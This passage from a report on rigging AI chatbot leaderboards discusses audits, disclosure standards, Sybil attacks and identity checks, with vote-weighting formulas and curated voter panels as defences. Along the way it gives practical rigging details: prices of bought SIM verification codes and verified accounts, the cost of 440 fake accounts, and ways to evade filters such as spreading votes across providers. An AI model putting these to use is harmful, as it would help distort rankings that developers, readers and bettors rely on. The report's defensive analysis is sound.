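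The delay would inconvenience developers, who want a rank on launch day, and readers, who want to know how a new model compares. It would not stop false votes that the slower checks also missed, and an attacker who planned far enough ahead could still vote before the cut-off. But unlike a later correction, the delay would give investigators time to act before a headline or a payout.

### What an outside auditor would need

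Arena's policy says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", but outsiders can use that data to check only the leaderboard calculation, not the vote filters.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, shows that an audit can fail without complete records. The counter on its companion arena showed 1,587 accepted votes. Each vote involves two models, so the models' totals should have added up to 3,174 appearances, but they came to 2,914. The researchers thought a cap on votes per visitor or the presence of other models might explain the difference, but they couldn't check because the full record of votes was unpublished.

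An auditor would need the rejected votes as well as the accepted ones, with their times, the reasons for rejection and disguised identifiers that link votes from the same account or device. The auditor would also need to know how often the site showed each model. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Arena hadn't published the exact details, possibly to make manipulation harder.

With this access, an auditor could measure the filters' detection rate directly, much as the Media Rating Council's auditors generate activity to test an advertising system. The auditor could cast 1,000 false votes without warning the people who run the filters, and keep a sealed list so that Arena could later remove them all. If the filters caught 600, their detection rate for that kind of attack would be 60%, give or take 3 points. The uncertainty would be larger if the filters tended to remove whole accounts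 at once. To estimate the false-positive rate, the auditor could ask 500 verified people to vote normally. If the filters flagged none of them, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. These figures might not apply to attack methods that the auditor hadn't tried, but they would be the first of their kind for a major leaderboard.

The auditor should have no model on the leaderboard, because its findings would then be harder to dismiss. Researchers from two model developers, Cohere and the Allen Institute for AI, worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

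Someone would also have to insist on the audit, as advertisers do. Developers could make it a condition of buying Arena's evaluations, though some might prefer less scrutiny. Prediction markets have a more direct interest, because a rigged ranking can cost their customers money. They could refuse to settle bets on an unaudited leaderboard.

### What a standard would have to require

Leaderboards appear to have no equivalent of the Media Rating Council. A standard for them would have to define false votes by a procedure rather than by intent, which is as hard to prove for votes as for clicks. It would also have to require operators to delay new results or label them preliminary, and to keep rejected votes long enough for auditors to examine them.

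A standard for votes should require that the false votes the filters probably missed be too few to change a model's published rank. A fixed percentage limit on errors, like the council's 5%, wouldn't work because a smaller share of false votes can distort the score of a model with more votes. By the earlier arithmetic, shifting a score by its own margin of error takes false wins equal to about 6.5% of the total for a model with 1,000 votes, but less than 0.5% for one with 194,909.

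Operators would also have to publish how many votes they excluded from each board and why, along with the detection and false-positive rates from audits. *RSI Arena* shows that publishing the number of excluded votes is practical. But the share of votes it discarded fell from 23% to 9% between rounds, and readers can't tell from the totals alone whether people voted more carefully or the filters missed more.

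The main objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers, and some evidence supports this. In the smaller simulation by Min and colleagues, attackers gained more places when they had past votes as well as the public scores. Publishing the exact filter rules would show attackers how much they could do without being caught. Even publishing detection rates for each kind of attack would show them which kind is least likely to be caught.

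An operator can avoid most of this by giving the rules and full records only to auditors and publishing monthly totals and overall error rates. The Media Rating Council makes a similar compromise by telling companies to share their decision rates only with vetted clients. Some defences don't depend on secrecy. A seven-day delay, for example, still works when everyone knows about it. Arena could also publish complete votes between retired models, which would let outsiders study its voters while revealing little about the models now competing for first place.

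## Can identity checks or a different formula make false votes pointless?

A leaderboard's operator wouldn't need to recognise every false vote if nobody could cast enough of them to change the ranking. The operator could check that each voter is a different person, or calculate the ranking so that a few hundred votes can't change it.

The first approach runs into a problem that John Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, described in *The Sybil Attack* in 2002. A Sybil attack is one party posing as many separate participants. When a computer knows two others only through their messages, and no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct proof that they are separate is for both to do something at the same time that one alone couldn't do, such as solve two hard puzzles within a few seconds.

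Someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass this test as 100 participants. If the tests take place at different times, a single computer can pass them one after another and pose as any number of participants. Voters arrive at a leaderboard over weeks, so CAPTCHAs and the small calculations that TTS Arena sets can slow an attacker but can't prove that two accounts belong to two people.

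Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help. If any three accounts could admit a fourth, an attacker with three accounts could admit as many more as they liked.

Douceur concluded that large networks can't prevent Sybil attacks in practice without a central authority. Some systems depend on one implicitly. For example, a limit on votes per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur didn't explain how an authority could make sure each person gets only one identity.

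### What a false identity costs

Email providers are the weakest authority on identity, because anyone can open many accounts for free. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that neither email addresses nor phone numbers are scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

Requiring a phone number adds a cost to each fake account. Many sites text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), in *Science*, introduced an index of daily prices for these codes on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed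 across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID.

Prices also differ by platform, averaging $1.02 for a WhatsApp code and 10 cents for an Instagram one. WhatsApp users can see each other's numbers, so a fake account needs a number from the right country. Other voters on a leaderboard wouldn't see the number, so an attacker could buy one from the cheapest country the site accepts.

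Not every code works. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many sites can recognise and block virtual numbers, but a vendor's physical SIM card looks much like an ordinary customer's.

A payment card is harder to get, but people can use virtual cards to evade the check. Charging a fee would work better, since 440 accounts at $5 each would cost $2,200. But honest voters get nothing for their votes, so few would pay, and the fee would exclude poorer people first.

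Identity documents are even scarcer. A site typically asks for a photo of the document and a selfie, but AI tools can fake both, and attackers can buy photos of real people holding their passports. Adler and colleagues mention an American service that can catch some false driving licences, but it doesn't compare the applicant's face with the photo on record. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* reports a trade in accounts that have already passed an identity check, so attackers can also buy one of those and skip the check.

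World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's eyes instead. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the iris pattern into a code, and checks that the person hasn't registered before, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. This makes it hard for one person to register twice, but people can still give their ID to someone else. According to Cryptonewz (2023), the company said people had received incentives to sign up and send their verified IDs to a third party's app.

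The prices of these IDs are uncertain. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* describes offers of iris scans from Cambodia for under $30, but it was unclear whether the scans were genuine. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, the crypto investigator ZachXBT later shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for 50 cents. An advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts worked or that anyone could buy hundreds of them.

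Suppose a leaderboard let each account start 100 battles. The 44,000 battles in the earlier example, which would raise a model by about 5 points, would then take 440 accounts:

| Check | Price per account | Cost of 440 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| British phone number | $0.10 | $44 |
| American phone number | $0.26 | $114 |
| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $2,169 |
| World ID, price in ZachXBT's screenshot | $0.50 | $220 |
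| World ID, price offered in 2023 | under $30 | under $13,200 |

Even the highest total is well below the $25,000 that the bettor in the earlier example could spend without expecting a loss.

Governments can raise these prices. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, the businesses that run these banks of cards. Russia banned registering accounts for other people. By September 2025 vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers, but some still operated from Russia and sold codes for other countries' numbers.

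### Proving only that someone is a person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person, without revealing who they are. In the system Adler and colleagues describe, an issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The check includes something offline, such as a visit or a passport, because AI can't turn up in person.

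When the holder later visits a website, their device provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The site gives them a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the ones they have on other sites. Even if the issuer and several sites combined their records, they couldn't trace the person's activity. All this depends on the underlying cryptography, which the issuer would have to replace if anyone found a serious weakness.

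These credentials would make a ban much more effective. A banned attacker can replace an American phone number for 26 cents, but would have to find another person to replace a credential. The site could also link all votes cast with one credential, which would give its filters more evidence about each voter.

Adler and colleagues want several credential issuers, so that no single organisation controls who can take part online. But each person could then hold one credential from each issuer, so with five issuers, 88 people could supply the 440 accounts.

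People could also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Requiring regular credential renewal would help, because a buyer would have to keep going back to the original holder. Limiting how many accounts each credential can open would also reduce what a seller could offer.

### Real people can still cast false votes

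Identity checks can't stop people from voting dishonestly under their own names. People paid to vote for a model and employees of the company that made it are real people who can each have one account. A developer with 1,000 willing employees would need 44 battles from each to reach 44,000. Personhood credentials would make such a campaign harder to trace because they hide names. A document check would reveal the names, but the site would still have to find out where each person worked.

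The privacy risk is unusually high on a chatbot leaderboard because each vote comes with a conversation. A site that knew voters' legal names could link them to questions about their health, work or relationships. Collecting biometric data can also lead to trouble with regulators. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator ordered the company behind World to stop processing data there, and World said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update.

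Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right document or phone, or who live far from an Orb. Others may decide that one or two votes aren't worth the trouble. If a check drove away half of the honest voters, the margins of error would grow by about 40%. A model would have, for example, 10,000 votes instead of 20,000, so an attacker could raise it by 5 points with about 145 false wins instead of 290. The people most willing to complete the check might also be those who care most about which model wins.

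A leaderboard could avoid some of these losses by making the check optional and publishing a second ranking based only on verified voters. A large difference between the two rankings would be worth investigating, although verified voters might simply have different tastes.

### Giving some votes less influence

The simplest change to the formula is to cap the number of votes counted from each person. This would barely affect honest voters. On Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, people with fewer than 20 battles supplied 95.3% of all battles, according to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), so a cap of 20 votes per person would discard less than 5% of the data. But an attacker could still cast 290 false votes with 15 accounts.

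Counting only each person's first vote on each model would be stricter, since 290 wins for one model would take 290 accounts. Honest voters would again lose little. If 300 models were equally likely to appear, someone who voted in 20 battles would see about 37 different models in 40 answers. But this rule would do little against the attack by Min and colleagues that uses votes between other models. It also depends on the identity check, because 290 American phone numbers cost only about $75.

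Leaderboards could also give more weight to voters with a good record. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* notes that other online voting systems often calculate reputation scores from users' past votes. But most honest voters leave before they have built up a record. About 60% of Showdown's users had taken part in three battles or fewer.

Suppose a vote from a new account counts for 0.2 and one from an established account counts for 1. A model has 20,000 votes, of which 18,000 come from new accounts, so all 20,000 together weigh 5,600. An attacker with new accounts would need about 410 false wins to raise the model by 5 points, compared with 290 if all votes counted equally. An attacker with established accounts would need only about 80. The attacker could build a good record by voting in line with the public ranking, or buy old accounts from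 the sellers that DomainTools describes. The weighting would also widen the margin of error by about a third, because most honest votes would count for less.

### Fitting methods that resist outliers

The median that Kleine Buening and colleagues use in training keeps one rater's extreme claims from distorting the result. It helps less on a leaderboard because each vote can only be a win, a loss or a tie. No single vote can be extreme, and a false win for a leading model looks the same as an honest one.

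A median can help if the operator first sorts the votes into groups. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 battles, and the operator divides the votes into 20 equal groups by internet provider. If an attacker casts 290 false wins through one provider, the model's score in that group rises by about 80 points. The average of the 20 group scores rises by 4 points, but the median typically rises by less than 1. However, the median's margin of error is about a quarter wider than the average's.

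The attacker can defeat this by spreading the votes evenly across providers, which raises every group's score, and therefore the median, by about 5 points. Rented home connections make this easy. Grouping voters by the country of their phone number would make the attack more expensive, but the attacker could still concentrate on the half of the countries where numbers are cheaper. Countries with few voters would also have as much influence on the ranking as those with many.

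### Ranks that a few hundred votes can't swap

Like Arena, Showdown treats models as tied when their scores are too close to separate. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than their margins of error. On a 2026 copy of the board from Scale Labs, four models with scores between 1,062 and 1,071 shared first place. A few false votes could reorder those four scores without changing any model's rank.

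But models near the edge of a tie are still easy to move. On Showdown's board of 20 September 2025, the bottom of GPT-5 Chat's interval was 1,105.3 and the top of Claude Opus 4.1's was 1,102.6, so the intervals didn't overlap and Claude ranked second. Claude's margin of error suggests it had about 7,000 votes, so by the earlier arithmetic about 60 false wins would have given it a share of first place. In the vote-removal study by Huang, Shen and colleagues, ranking by intervals made first place harder to change on some boards but easier to change on Search Arena.

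The margin of error is also the wrong width for this purpose, because it allows for chance but not for cheating. An operator could instead treat two models as tied if an attack that its filters might miss could close the gap. If that attack were 500 false wins, the required gap would depend on the number of votes:

| Votes on the model | Rise in score from 500 false wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 points |
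| 20,000 | 8.5 points |
| 194,909 | 0.9 points |

The rank of a model with the minimum 1,000 votes would mean almost nothing, since only 26 points separated first and tenth place on Arena's November board. At 20,000 votes, the rule would merge about three neighbouring places. This would matter little to readers, because voters barely distinguish such close models, but developers would lose many of the first places they advertise.

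Merging ranks wouldn't stop people from rigging bets, because Kalshi and Polymarket break ties by score. The operator would also have to round the published scores, for example to the nearest 10 points. Even then, a few false votes could push a score from 1,524 to 1,525, which would raise the published score from 1,520 to 1,530.

### What voting theory rules out

No formula can remove every incentive to vote dishonestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a version of this in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, either one voter always decides the result, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

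For example, suppose 100 people each vote for one of three models. If 45 prefer A, 40 prefer B, and 15 prefer C but like B better than A, then A wins when everyone votes honestly. If C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins with 55 votes, and they avoid the result they like least.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Arena, where voters pick the better of two answers instead of ranking models. Most voters probably don't care which model comes first. But as long as a vote for a model can help its rank, its supporters can gain by voting for it even when its answer is worse. Only a formula that ignores their votes would prevent this entirely.

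The theorem also doesn't measure how much a dishonest voter can gain. One false vote among 20,000 has almost no effect, so a formula can be open to manipulation in theory and still be safe against any single voter. The danger comes from one party controlling many votes, and a formula can remove the incentive to lie without preventing this. For example, a simple majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, but someone with enough fake accounts can still decide the result.

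### Leaderboards that choose their voters

Showdown and HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, both use people whose backgrounds the operator knows:

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Anyone | Contributors on Scale AI's Outlier platform | People recruited through Prolific in the UK and US |
| Payment for voting | None | None, but free use of leading models | £9 an hour |
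| Who chooses the models | The site | The user chooses one and the site the other | The site |
| Number of votes | 9.2 million on the text board | 5,400 to 55,200 on each of five leading models | 50,769 votes with a clear winner |

Scale AI allows each verified user one account. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), it can verify users' country, education, profession, language and age because they already work on Outlier. Contributors use a chat app for their own purposes and sometimes see an optional invitation to compare two answers. They also have something to lose, since an Outlier account can earn them money. But AlgorithmWatch found people offering to rent Outlier accounts, so verification doesn't guarantee that the person voting is the one Scale AI checked.

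Showdown's design also removes one of the main obstacles to vote-rigging. One of the two answers always comes from the model the user has been talking to, and users can switch models whenever they like, so a partisan can make sure the target model appears in every comparison. They would still have to recognise its answer, but the preceding conversation would give them plenty of examples of its style. In principle, 290 false wins would take about 290 comparisons instead of 44,000 battles, although users can't control how often the invitations appear. Scale AI acknowledges that its leaderboard could be open to manipulation.

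Outsiders can't check for it, because Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind the ranking. The company says withholding them stops developers from tuning their models to the leaderboard. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the results, since Meta invested $14.3 billion in it, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*. The investment shows no sign of having helped Meta on the September 2025 board, where its Llama 4 Maverick tied for last place.

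HUMAINE, the system described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), gives voters less control. Its 23,404 participants each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. They had to send at least three messages before choosing a winner. An AI model checked for one-word messages, copied text and attempts to game the system, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of participants. This check can catch people who make no effort, but someone could pass it by having a chatbot write the messages.

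An attacker would need few false votes to shift a score on this panel, but would find it hard to get enough people in to cast them. By June 2026 HUMAINE had 51 models and 23,707 participants, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which works out to about 2,000 decisive votes per model. About 90 false wins would shift one model's score by its margin of error. If the site paired models at random, the attacker would need about 2,300 comparisons to be shown the target model 90 times. That would take more than 1,000 participants at the panel's average number of comparisons per person.

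### What a panel gains and loses

Knowing who the voters are lets HUMAINE adjust its results to match the census, which can change a ranking considerably. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Prolific later found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge answers, but small differences between groups can still move a model several places when scores are close.

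Showdown's panel is geographically broad but not typical of the public. Nearly 89% of its users had a college education, and their median age was 31. Scale AI contrasts its users, who come from more than 100 countries, with the hobbyists on other leaderboards, but Arena has had users in 150 countries, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

Panels also ask different questions. About 72% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were requests for technical help, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well models program. Its participants had to think of a topic for a paid task, whereas many of Arena's visitors arrive with a question of their own. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes this as a basic trade-off, because a known group of voters gives researchers more control but the results may not carry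 over to ordinary use.

The other limit is money. A HUMAINE task takes about 15 minutes, so each comparison costs about £2.25 in pay. Matching the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text board would cost about £21 million.

A smaller panel could instead check an open leaderboard's closest contests. On Arena, 26 points separate first place from tenth. To have an 80% chance of confirming a lead that size, a panel would need about 1,400 direct comparisons between the two models, costing around £3,200. Confirming a 5-point lead would take about 38,000 comparisons and £85,000. A panel could expose a campaign that had lifted a model from tenth place to first, but catching one that had moved a model up a single place would be expensive. The two rankings could also differ because the panel and the open voters have different tastes. It would be stronger evidence of rigging if a model kept rising on the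 open board while repeated panel tests showed no change.
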